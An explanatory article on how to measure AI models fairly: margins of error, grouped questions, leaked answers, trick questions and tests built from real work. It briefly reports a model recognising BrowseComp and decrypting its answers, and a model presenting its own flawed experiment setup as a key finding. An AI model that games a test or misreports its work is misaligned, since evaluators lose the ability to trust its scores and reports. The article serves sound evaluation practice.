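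√((d − g²) ÷ n) = √((0.15 − 0.05²) ÷ 200), or 2.7 points.

The 95% margin of error on the five-point lead therefore shrinks from 8.2 points to 5.3, which is still slightly more than the lead. If the models were equally good, each of the 30 questions on which they differ would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would happen about 10% of the time. With twice as many questions and the same proportions, the margin would be 3.8 points, which is smaller than the lead.

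Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their margins of error overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test. On its August 2025 leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, Scale AI ranked one model below another only if their margins didn't overlap, so models scoring 21.64 ± 1.61 and 19.20 ± 1.54 shared second place. Their 2.4-point gap is significant, because even an unpaired comparison gives it a margin of only 2.2 points.

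A paired comparison needs the results for every question, but many testers publish only totals. Wang suggests using the standard error of one model's score to estimate the paired standard error of the gap, because the two are usually about equal in comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. In the example, the paired standard error is 2.7 points and the single-model one is 2.8. By this rule, the one-point lead of GPT-6 Astra over Gemini 3.8 Flash on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it is weak evidence that Astra is better. Testers who have the individual results can use free software such as the *evalci* (2026) library, which handles paired comparisons and related questions.

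### Questions that come in groups

Suppose the 200 questions consist of 40 engineering drawings with five questions about each. A model that misreads a drawing may get all five wrong. If it gets all five right or all five wrong on every drawing, the tester has only 40 independent results, and the margin of error at 80% accuracy grows from 5.5 points to 12.4.

Most cases are less extreme. If questions come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of r, the margin of error is multiplied by √(1 + (m − 1) × r). If r is 0.5, the margin for the engineering questions is 9.6 points.

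Miller measured the effect on real models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, grouping the versions of each problem raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. A tester who writes several versions of one question should treat them as a group too.

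### Several attempts at each question

A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Epoch AI therefore runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and averages the results. To calculate the margin, a tester should average the attempts at each question, then apply the formula for partial credit to the 198 averages. Treating the 3,168 answers as separate questions would give a margin of only one point at 90% accuracy, which is far too narrow.

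More attempts at each question reduce only the part of the error that comes from the model's inconsistency. In an example from Miller, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, four attempts halve the variance compared with one, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute, because it can change the average score and increase the differences between questions.

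Averaging works best when combined with pairing. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of single attempts can detect a difference between two typical models only if they are at least 11 points apart. Pairing the results and averaging them over many attempts lowers this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

Instead of averaging, some testers report pass@k, the share of questions the model answers correctly at least once in k attempts, or pass^k, the share it answers correctly in all k. If every attempt has an independent 0.9 probability of being correct, pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, and pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

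Real results differ from this because a model's chance of success varies between questions. All three models in this table average 90% accuracy.

| Chance of success on each attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every question | 99.99% | 66% |
| 100% on four-fifths of the questions, 50% on the rest | 98.75% | 81% |
| 100% on nine-tenths of the questions, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% |

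A model that has learned a wrong fact will probably repeat the mistake on every attempt, so the bottom row is more realistic for factual questions than the top one. A tester has to measure pass@4 and pass^4 because accuracy alone doesn't determine them.

pass@k is useful when something else can pick out the right answer, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. It is a poor measure for multiple choice, where random guessing among four options gives a pass@4 of 68%. pass^k suits work that has to succeed every time, such as processing refunds.

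In majority voting, the model answers each question several times, and the tester marks only its most common answer. On questions with two possible answers, this helps where the model tends to be right and hurts where it tends to be wrong. If the model has a 60% chance of being right on each attempt, a vote of five raises its chance to 68%, but if it has a 40% chance, the vote lowers it to 32%.

In best-of-several reporting, either a checker picks one of the chatbot's several answers to each question, or the tester publishes only the best complete run. Using a checker is legitimate if users will have the same checker. Publishing only the best run is misleading because the best of ten runs typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations above their average by luck alone.

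Companies sometimes change these methods. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI scored o1 on AIME, the mathematics competition, by taking a vote among 64 answers to each question, but used only 8 answers for o3. By GPT-5, it had apparently dropped voting and added tools. Anthropic switched between averaging 5 and 10 runs on GPQA, which matters less because the number of runs averaged affects the margin of error but not the expected score.

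### Leaked questions and answers

Leakage, also called contamination, means that questions or answers reach the model's training data, or that the model can find them during the test.

The Soofi S developers accidentally trained their model on paraphrased GPQA questions in English and German. GPQA consists only of test questions, but the site that hosts it labels the file "train" by default, and the developers' program collected files with that label. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during the training phase that included the paraphrased questions.

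*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* explains why nobody noticed the leak at first. The GPQA score rose gradually, with no jump when the leaked questions entered the training data, and scores on other benchmarks rose by similar amounts. Nobody can tell how much of the 11-point gain came from the leak. Outsiders found the questions by reading the published training data, and the developers withdrew the GPQA scores. Most leading companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders could not find a similar mistake in it.

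Leakage can also make a benchmark useless. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI says it dropped this widely used set of programming tasks because of training leakage and flawed tests.

Answers can also leak through web search. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested Tongyi Deep Research, an AI agent that searches the web, on six medical question sets. On MedMCQA, an older and widely copied set, the agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. On 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 15.4% without search and 24.8% with it.

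The researchers estimate that leakage inflated accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4 points, but the evidence for this figure is weak. The figure matches the difference between accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 whose search results included no suspicious web addresses (20.8%). With so few questions, chance could easily produce that difference, and the 77 may differ in difficulty from the full set. The researchers' detector found the actual answer on only three of the 149 questions, which could account for at most 2 points. Most of the gain from search on this exam therefore probably came from useful information, but leakage is a much more serious problem on MedMCQA.

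A capable model may also search for the test's answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and decrypted its answers. Anthropic identified 11 unintended solutions in one version of the test, blocked the sources and reran those questions. Claude still got 8 of them right, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

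### Private questions, canary strings and fresh questions

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of leakage. A model may have trained on the question itself, on its source document, on later news that reveals the answer, or on many questions with the same pattern. It may also find the answer during the test. No common remedy prevents all five kinds, and the paper argues that keeping the questions private prevents only training on the questions themselves.

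| Remedy | What it helps to prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Training on the questions | Training on their sources |
| Canary string | Accidental training on marked files | Copies without the string |
| Fresh questions | Training on the questions or on later news | Familiar patterns, and search once the answers are online |

Private questions have other drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the answer key, and a tester who uses a company's API still has to send the company the questions. Comparing a model's scores on private and public sets reveals only large leaks. With 2,500 public questions, 500 equally hard private ones and scores near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is almost 5 percentage points.

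A canary string is a unique, random piece of text that the tester puts in every file containing the questions. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on one of those files. The method depends on developers' cooperation, and it would probably have missed the paraphrased questions in the Soofi S data.

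Questions written after a model's training data ends are the strongest protection against training leakage, but each new set needs new experts and new checks. To limit leakage through search, testers can turn search off, block known sources and review the record of what the model looked up. Angulo and colleagues don't consider it a safeguard to instruct the model not to look for the answers, because the model may not follow the instruction. They also want testers to report search leakage for each run, because a benchmark's builders can't know what a future model will find.

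### Comparing models that took different questions

A tester who regularly replaces the questions can't compare raw scores from different versions of the test. Item response theory, which also underlies AdvScore, addresses this by estimating each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is σ(ability − difficulty), where σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. Truong and colleagues show that this form follows if a model's total score contains all the relevant information about its ability.

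Suppose an older model scores 73% on the old questions and 38% on the new ones, and that all questions within a set are equally hard. These scores are 1.5 units apart on the logistic curve σ, so the new set is 1.5 units harder. A newer model takes only the new questions and scores 50%. Moving it 1.5 units up the curve gives an estimate of 82% on the old set, so it is probably better than the older model, even though its 50% is lower than the older model's 73%.

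The method needs a link between the sets, such as models tested on both or questions that appear in both. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether the new questions are harder or the new models are weaker. Several links are better than one, because if a single older model is the only link, any error in its two scores carries over to the estimate. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index compares models on a much larger scale. *Included benchmarks* describes the index's single statistical model, which is fitted to 59 benchmarks and covers 264 AI models.

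In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson applied a version that also estimates how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. They used the results of 29 models on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but had to drop 85 questions that no model got right. The ranking by estimated ability correlated at 0.857 with the ranking by raw accuracy. The estimates were least precise for the strongest models, which are usually the ones readers want to compare.

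Sharma and colleagues also conclude that the exam measures a single general ability, but their main statistic is weak evidence for this. They calculated it from a statistical model that already assumes one ability, and with hundreds of questions it comes out close to 1 almost automatically. If chatbots have different strengths, a chatbot's estimated ability will depend on which questions it answered. Wang adds that a few questions can't give a reliable estimate when a chatbot's answers vary a lot between attempts. If both chatbots can answer the same questions, a paired comparison is safer because it doesn't assume anything about how ability and difficulty combine.

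## Trick questions and what failures on them show

A model that has memorised a published question may repeat the old answer when the question changes, so altered questions can expose leakage. Testers more often use them, and other trick questions, to support the broader claim that a model which solves hard problems but fails an easy one was matching patterns rather than reasoning. Whether a failure supports that claim depends on how the tester built the question and what they compared it with.

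### Five kinds of trick question

The last example in this table is adapted from Humanity's First Exam, a recent test from Google DeepMind. The others are invented.

| Construction | Example | Tempting answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | Why is the greatest bending moment in an evenly loaded beam with built-in ends always in the middle? | An explanation | It isn't; it is at the walls |
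| Familiar puzzle with one detail changed | A farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, in a boat that holds all of them. How many crossings? | Seven | One |
| Irrelevant detail added | A builder orders 40 bolts on Monday and 30 on Tuesday. Five of Tuesday's are slightly short. How many did she order? | 65 | 70 |
| Correct option removed | The question about the built-in beam, with only 45, 60 and 90 kN·m as options | 45 | None of them |
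| Elementary visual or counting task | How many of the mugs at the front of this photo have no steam rising from them? | A miscount | 4 |

The mug question is a trick question only in a loose sense. Nobody has altered it, and there is no familiar wrong answer that the model might give instead of the right one, so a wrong count is more likely to mean that the model misread the picture.

### Humanity's First Exam

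*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models do things that people find easy. The team began with social media posts showing elementary mistakes by newly released models, built a pilot set of 500 prompts, and sorted the skills involved into 23 narrow types, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. They then wrote new "seed" prompts for each type.

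The team accepted a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The seed also had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a failure on it had to look absurd, a criterion the team calls "Shock Value". The team accepted 321 seeds.

The finished exam has 544 prompts covering 20 of the skills, in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each family has a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. For each seed in the final set, at least three of four human raters answered correctly. DeepMind has published 112 of the prompts and keeps the other 432 private.

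The team tested 18 models without web search or code. Their main measure applies pass^4 to whole families, so a model has to answer all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 right answers. The top five models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try but averaged 85.8% on families. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on families. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on families, Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%, and the weakest model 18.6%.

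These family scores differ from ordinary accuracy. Astra missed full marks on about one family in 13, but only about one answer in 45 was wrong. If those wrong answers had been scattered at random, Astra would have completed 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of the families. It completed far more, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a small number of families. Those families were not total failures, since the top five models all reached 100% on the corresponding pass@4 measure, which credits a family that the model can solve at least once.

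### What the screen lets through

A seed passed this screen if at least one of 20 attempts, four by each of five models, was wrong. Suppose every model has the same chance of answering a seed correctly, and the attempts are independent.

| Chance of a right answer on each attempt | Chance that the seed passes the screen |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 95% | 64% |
| 80% | 99% |

If a seed question passes when at least one of 20 answers is wrong, a question that every model gets right 99% of the time still passes about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). If a writer drafts 900 questions like that and 100 that models get right 80% of the time, about 263 pass, and about 164 of those are questions that models almost always answer correctly.

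The selection rule for Humanity's First Exam is close to the opposite of the rule for Humanity's Last Exam, which kept an exact-answer question only if every model failed it. In Humanity's First Exam, the smallest model on the panel may have been the only one to fail a given prompt, and it may have failed only once. Regression to the mean would therefore predict high single-try scores on the finished exam, even if models had not improved since the screening in May and June 2026.

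The screen also removed seeds that no model missed, and the last criterion favoured failures that would look ridiculous in a screenshot. Both choices suit a test meant to find weaknesses and separate models. Because of them, a 3% error rate on this exam can't be taken as the error rate on easy questions in general, let alone on the questions people ask at work.

### Most of the remaining errors are visual

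Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. In one public prompt, the model has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. More reasoning time helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

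Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts (58%), which explains some of this imbalance, but the average image prompt still produced at least twice as many wrong answers as the average text prompt. A law firm that will give a chatbot only text should ask for the score on the 57 text families, because the overall score mostly measures how well the chatbot handles images.

### Medical questions with the right option replaced

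Humanity's First Exam uses new questions, while other researchers alter existing ones and compare a model's answers to the two versions. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The correct option in each was replaced with "None of the other answers", which should then be correct. A clinician checked every altered question and confirmed this for 68 of them. Six models were told to reason step by step and answered both versions of those 68.

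| Model | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3–92.6% | 48.5–61.8% | 26.5–36.8 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 points |

(The article's text and its results table disagree about which of the three models in the third row had which drop.)

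The altered version of a question is harder than the original. In the original, a model can pick the option that looks best, but in the altered version it has to reject every other option, including ones that a doctor might call second best. Bedi and colleagues are therefore a little too strict when they argue that a model that really reasons should do equally well on both because the clinical reasoning is the same. Still, every model faced the same extra difficulty, and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost far less accuracy than the rest. This fits the idea that the others were relying more on recognising a familiar answer.

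The technique comes from *None of the Others* (2025), which applied it to 13,346 MMLU questions after removing those with options such as "All of the above", which would conflict with the new option. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), a similar replacement cut accuracy from 63.2% to 28.5%. *From Small to Large* tested twelve models on 2,576 medical questions with and without the answer options. Removing the options lowered accuracy by 31.3 points on average, and by about 24 to 40 points for individual models. Some of that drop occurs because models can no longer guess among the options, and counting borderline answers more leniently reduces the average drop to 25.4 points.

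All six models in the study by Bedi and colleagues are now old. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested newer ones (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max), but it used different alterations, so it doesn't repeat the earlier study. When the alteration introduced a contradiction, DeepSeek changed its judgement 5.9% of the time, Gemini 10.3% and Qwen 15%. GPT-5 did so most often, and in 5 of 40 cases it was the only model to change a correct judgement. On a task about which problem was most urgent, all four changed their answers only about 5% of the time. These effects are much smaller than the drops in the 2025 study, though with so few cases the differences between models are uncertain.

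Models with similar scores on the ordinary questions can react very differently to altered ones. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found this in five other stress tests, which included removing images and changing the incorrect answer choices.

### Questions with no valid option

Another kind of experiment removes the right option without replacing it. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, October 2026) did this to 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The prompt included an instruction to reply ABSTAIN if none of the listed options was valid, and a marking scheme that gave 4 for a correct answer, −1 for an invalid choice and 0 for abstaining.

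A model might choose a wrong option because it never knew the answer, so Kim and Jung also separately examined the questions that the model had answered correctly in every run of the original version. This removes most lucky guesses, because a model guessing among ten options has a 10% chance of being right in one run but only a 0.1% chance of being right in all three. The last column of this table covers only these consistently solved questions.

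| Model | Accuracy on originals | Abstained after removal | Chose an invalid option on reliably solved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 85.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 69.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 45.5% |

Accuracy on the original questions poorly predicts the results in the other columns. Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini scored within a point of each other on the original questions, but Gemini abstained 21 points more often when the answer was missing.

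When the prompt stated the penalty but didn't mention that all the options might be wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose an invalid option on 31.2% of the questions it reliably solved, compared with 9.1% when the prompt said so explicitly. For GPT-4.1-nano, the figures were 75.7% and 45.5%. Much of the failure therefore came from assuming that one of the options is right, as it is in most exam questions.

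Changing the penalty to −0.5 or −2 made almost no difference. Kim and Jung take this to mean that the failures don't depend on the particular penalty, but all three penalties are small compared with the 4 marks for a correct answer. With a penalty of 1, choosing an option raises the expected score if it is more than 20% likely to be right. The threshold is 11% for a penalty of 0.5 and 33% for a penalty of 2. A model that finds no match for its own result, but suspects that one option is the same number in another form, could therefore choose that option and still be acting sensibly under the scoring rule. A penalty of 12 would raise the threshold to 75% and make a much better test.

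Kim and Jung also tried two of the models on 340 questions from several subjects. GPT-5-mini got 94% of the originals right but chose an invalid option on 42.2% of the altered versions of those it had solved reliably. This may show that the problem is worse outside mathematics, or that leftover options in other subjects are more often partly right, even after filtering to remove such cases.

### GSM-Symbolic and what happened next

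In the best-known study of altered questions, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. According to the LessWrong post *revisiting gsm symbolic do 2026 frontier models still fail*, they claimed that scores varied noticeably between versions of the same question, that scores fell when the numbers changed, and that adding an irrelevant detail cut accuracy by up to 65%. Many people cited these results as evidence that language models can't reason.

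Later work weakened the second claim in particular. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the comparison on 20 open models and found a statistically significant difference between originals and variants in only eight. One small model, gemma-2b, scored 19% on the originals and 12% on the variants. That drop looks significant by itself (p = 0.03), but correcting for the number of models tested raises the p-value to 0.443, so it could easily be chance. Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants. The variants also contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder even for a model that has never seen the originals. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* had already used the Apple study as an example of why such comparisons need proper statistics.

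Eight significant results out of 20 is still far more than chance would produce, so changing the numbers did hurt some models. But these are small open models, and the 65% drop was the worst result among models from 2024, so it can't be assumed to apply to today's chatbots. The LessWrong post retests the claims, which its writer considers out of date, on 2026 frontier models.

### What the failures show

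People who take these failures seriously argue that a model which reasons from the meaning of a question should solve the river-crossing puzzle whether the farmer's boat is large or small. If it answers "seven crossings" both times, it has probably recognised the puzzle and repeated the usual solution. Critics reply that the altered question is often ambiguous, that people make the same mistakes, or that developers soon train the flaw away. A tester can check all three objections, but each needs a different control.

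The basic control is to give the same model the original question under the same conditions. If the model fails both versions, it may lack knowledge of the subject. If it reliably solves the original and fails the altered version, the alteration caused the failure. Kim and Jung's figures show the second pattern, so even GPT-5 sometimes chose a wrong option on a problem it could solve.

A twin can't show why the alteration caused the failure, because most alterations do more than one thing. In GSM-Symbolic, for example, the new numbers were also larger. To separate these effects, the tester can add a third version that has the same surface change without the trick. For the medical questions, the tester could replace a wrong option with "None of the other answers", leaving the original answer correct. A model that also does badly on this version is reacting to the phrase itself. *None of the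 Above, Less of the Right* includes both kinds of replacement.

Human experts need to check altered questions for ambiguity. In the medical study, the clinician could not confirm the new answer for 32 of the 100 altered questions, even though the originals came from an established exam. If the researchers had kept those 32, some of the answers marked as failures would have been reasonable. Suppose a model gets 90% on a set of engineering questions and 70% on the altered versions. If engineers who see only the altered versions agree with the key 98% of the time, the model is at fault, but if they agree 75% of the time, most of the drop may come from the questions. Agreement from one clinician who already knows the intended answer is weaker evidence than agreement from several who don't.

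Bedi and colleagues did not run their experiment on people, so they can't say how far doctors' scores would have dropped. People can fall for the trick too, and *None of the Above, Less of the Right* reports parallel patterns in human and model answers to this kind of question.

Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at Humanity's First Exam, below the 96% to 98% of the top five models. The selection of questions should have favoured the people, since every seed question had drawn a wrong answer from a model and most raters had to get it right. The exam may therefore show that the best models make different elementary mistakes from people, but it doesn't show that they make more. The raters' 90.8% also isn't comparable to the models' 85.8% on families, which requires 16 right answers. A person with an independent 90.8% chance on each answer would get all 16 right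 only 21% of the time, though people's mistakes probably cluster too.

However, doctors' errors on the same questions don't settle whether a model is reasoning, because both may be relying on habit. The human baseline matters most to a hospital choosing between doctors and models, while the twin question matters more to a researcher studying how a model reaches its answers.

Only new variants of a trick question can show whether a flaw is gone, because developers can train on the original once it becomes famous. A correct answer to the original is then weak evidence. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) argues that controlled variation should be the main tool of testing because a developer can target any fixed test after its release. A template that generates new names and numbers is an easy way to produce such variants, as long as the tester keeps the arithmetic equally hard.

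Newer models have improved on some tricks. In Kim and Jung's experiment, the abstention rate rose from 47.8% for GPT-4.1-nano to 81.1% for GPT-5-nano. The increase could come from better reasoning or from training on similar questions. To distinguish between these explanations, the tester would need a new kind of trick, because changing the numbers in an old template tests only whether the model has learned that template.

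DeepMind's private prompts are only a partial check for such training. The 112 public prompts make up 28 complete families, so with family scores near 90%, a gap of less than about 12 points between public and private scores could be chance. DeepMind is running a public contest until 15 December, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. New questions from outsiders are a better test of whether the weaknesses have gone than more variants of the old ones, although the contest again selects questions because models fail them.

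The evidence so far supports the pattern-matching side's claim that models sometimes give a habitual answer when they can work out the correct one. The results don't fit the stronger claim that models only match patterns. DeepSeek-R1 still got 57 of the 68 altered medical questions right, and GPT-5 rejected all the options on nearly 90% of the problems it reliably solved.

A tester who includes trick questions in an expert bank should score them separately, alongside the ordinary versions of the same questions. Suppose a model gets 90% on 180 ordinary questions and 40% on 20 trick questions. Its combined accuracy is 85%, the same as that of a model that gets 85% on both kinds. A buyer who sees only the total can't tell which model is easily misled by a change in wording.

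## Questions drawn from ordinary work and how the results differ

How much a weakness on trick questions matters to a buyer depends on how often such questions come up in real use. Suppose a model fails 40% of trick questions and 2% of ordinary ones. If a share *s* of users' questions are of the trick kind, the model's overall failure rate is

40% × *s* + 2% × (1 − *s*).

| Share of trick questions in real use | Overall failure rate |
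|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 5.8% |
| 1 in 4 | 11.5% |

A bank of trick questions can measure the model's 40% failure rate on such questions, but not *s*, the share of trick questions in ordinary work. The better model to buy can depend on *s*. A rival that fails 10% of trick questions and 3% of ordinary ones has a higher overall failure rate than the first model when 1 question in 100 is a trick (3.1% against 2.4%), and a lower one when 1 in 10 is (3.7% against 5.8%). The two models have the same overall failure rate when about 1 question in 31 is a trick.

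To estimate *s*, someone has to read a random sample of real questions and count the tricky ones. If an engineer finds 2 among 200, the estimate is 1%, but the 95% range runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. That range includes the break-even point, so 200 questions are too few to choose between these two models.

A question bank may overstate how often the model fails the trick questions that users actually ask, so the 40% failure rate may not hold for them. Humanity's First Exam, for instance, accepted a seed question only after some model had failed it. If the model fails only 15% of users' trick questions, and these make up 1 in 10 of all questions, its overall failure rate is 3.3%.

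### Drawing a representative sample

An engineering firm that wants to know how often its chatbot will mislead staff can test it directly on a sample of their questions. The firm first has to define the users and the tasks. "Every work question that our structural engineers typed into the chatbot in October" is a good definition because it describes a list that the firm can sample at random.

Chat logs are the most direct source of questions from ordinary work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announces a tool for exploring how people use ChatGPT, built on metadata from 8.3 million messages. Metadata on that scale can help a tester weight a sample, but writing the questions requires the text of real messages, which raises privacy problems.

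Logs also leave out work that people never bring to a chatbot, perhaps because it failed them once. A firm considering giving the chatbot more work should instead draw test questions from job records, such as timesheets, support tickets and finished reports.

The tester should keep the questions as people ask them at work. The beam question had to mention the walls because a question bank needs one correct answer. But an engineer in a hurry may well leave out the supports, and the sample should then leave them out too. The best reply is to ask about them, and the grader needs to give credit for asking.

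The person who normally approves the work should grade the chatbot's version by the usual standard of the trade, without knowing who or what produced it. The grader decides whether the work could be released unchanged.

The tester then has to choose the weights. Weighting by frequency estimates how often users will get a bad answer, while weighting by harm estimates how much harm the bad answers will do. In this invented example, a failed look-up does one unit of harm.

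| Kind of question | Share of questions | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Failures per 1,000 questions | Harm per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value | 70% | 1% | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Routine calculation | 25% | 4% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Safety check | 5% | 10% | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |

Although the overall failure rate is only 2.2%, safety checks make up 5% of the questions and cause 90% of the harm. A random sample of 300 questions would include only about 15 safety checks, and there is a 21% chance that the chatbot would get all 15 right. A better plan is stratified sampling, which here means drawing 100 questions of each kind and weighting the results by each kind's share of the log. The harm figures are guesses, so the firm should try several values before relying on the total.

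### Doctors on hard cases and ordinary ones

Microsoft used the same method to compare an AI system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on both very hard and fairly typical cases. Both the system and the physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests until they settled on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results in October, when the study appeared in *Science*.

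| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard published cases | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

The hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes cases to challenge and teach doctors. On these, the physicians scored 11 points lower than on the emergency cases, while the system scored 3 points higher. The difference presumably arose because the cases were selected for being difficult for people. HealthBench Hard, whose questions were chosen because models handle them badly, lowered the models' scores instead, so the effect of choosing hard questions depends on whom they were meant to be hard for.

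An earlier version of the study had only the journal cases. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* objected that diagnosing rare diseases is not the same as recognising common ones. The emergency cases largely answer this objection, because the system still leads on them. Its lead is 14 points smaller than on the journal cases, however, so quoting only the journal result would overstate its advantage in an ordinary emergency department.

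The two sets also differ in ways other than difficulty. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that the emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of hospital records. A published case usually ends in a firm diagnosis after a thorough work-up, so a persistent questioner has plenty to find, whereas an emergency record may contain little information and its final diagnosis may be uncertain. The models may also have seen some of the journal's cases in training. Either difference could explain why the system did no better on the easier set.

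The physicians' working conditions also matter. In the earlier version, 21 doctors without access to search engines, textbooks or colleagues correctly diagnosed 19.9% of the journal cases. In the new study, physicians without reference materials scored 22% and those with them scored 36%, according to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report. No specialists took part, although hospitals would normally send such cases to specialists or a team.

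These scores also aren't comparable with accuracy on a question bank, because the system had to find facts that a question bank would include in the question. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report by 字母榜, explains that one language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of three likely diagnoses, another picks up to three tests per round, and a third argues against whatever the group is leaning towards. The other two watch costs and check the work.

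In one case, a patient kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own ordered several tests for nerve disorders and missed the cause. MAI-DxO identified the patient's gastric bypass and low fruit intake, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. A multiple-choice question that mentioned the bypass, the diet and the teeth together would have left the model little to work out.

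Even the emergency cases are a simulation. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft plans to test the system with real patients at a Boston hospital.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI built a test from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October with six models and 11 tasks. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Graders marked the results against the criteria Epoch AI applies to human work.

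Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls this a failed task because Epoch AI would reject or send back work of that quality from an employee. The missing 35% may also contain the hardest criteria. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as a key finding about what the models could do. A grader who gave marks for a tidy write-up and a clear chart could still give a worthless experiment a decent score.

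In November, Epoch AI tested newer models on the staff tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's Capabilities Index, but Hong reports that Astra averaged 65% on the staff tasks and Fable 17 points more. Neither met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Benchmarks with short, separate questions give models little chance to make these mistakes.

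The 17-point gap is the best evidence so far that two models with similar benchmark scores can perform very differently at work, but it comes from only 11 tasks. If the difference between the models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error is about 17 points, as large as the gap. Epoch AI's work, researching and writing about AI, is also unusual, so other employers will have to guess how closely their own work resembles it.

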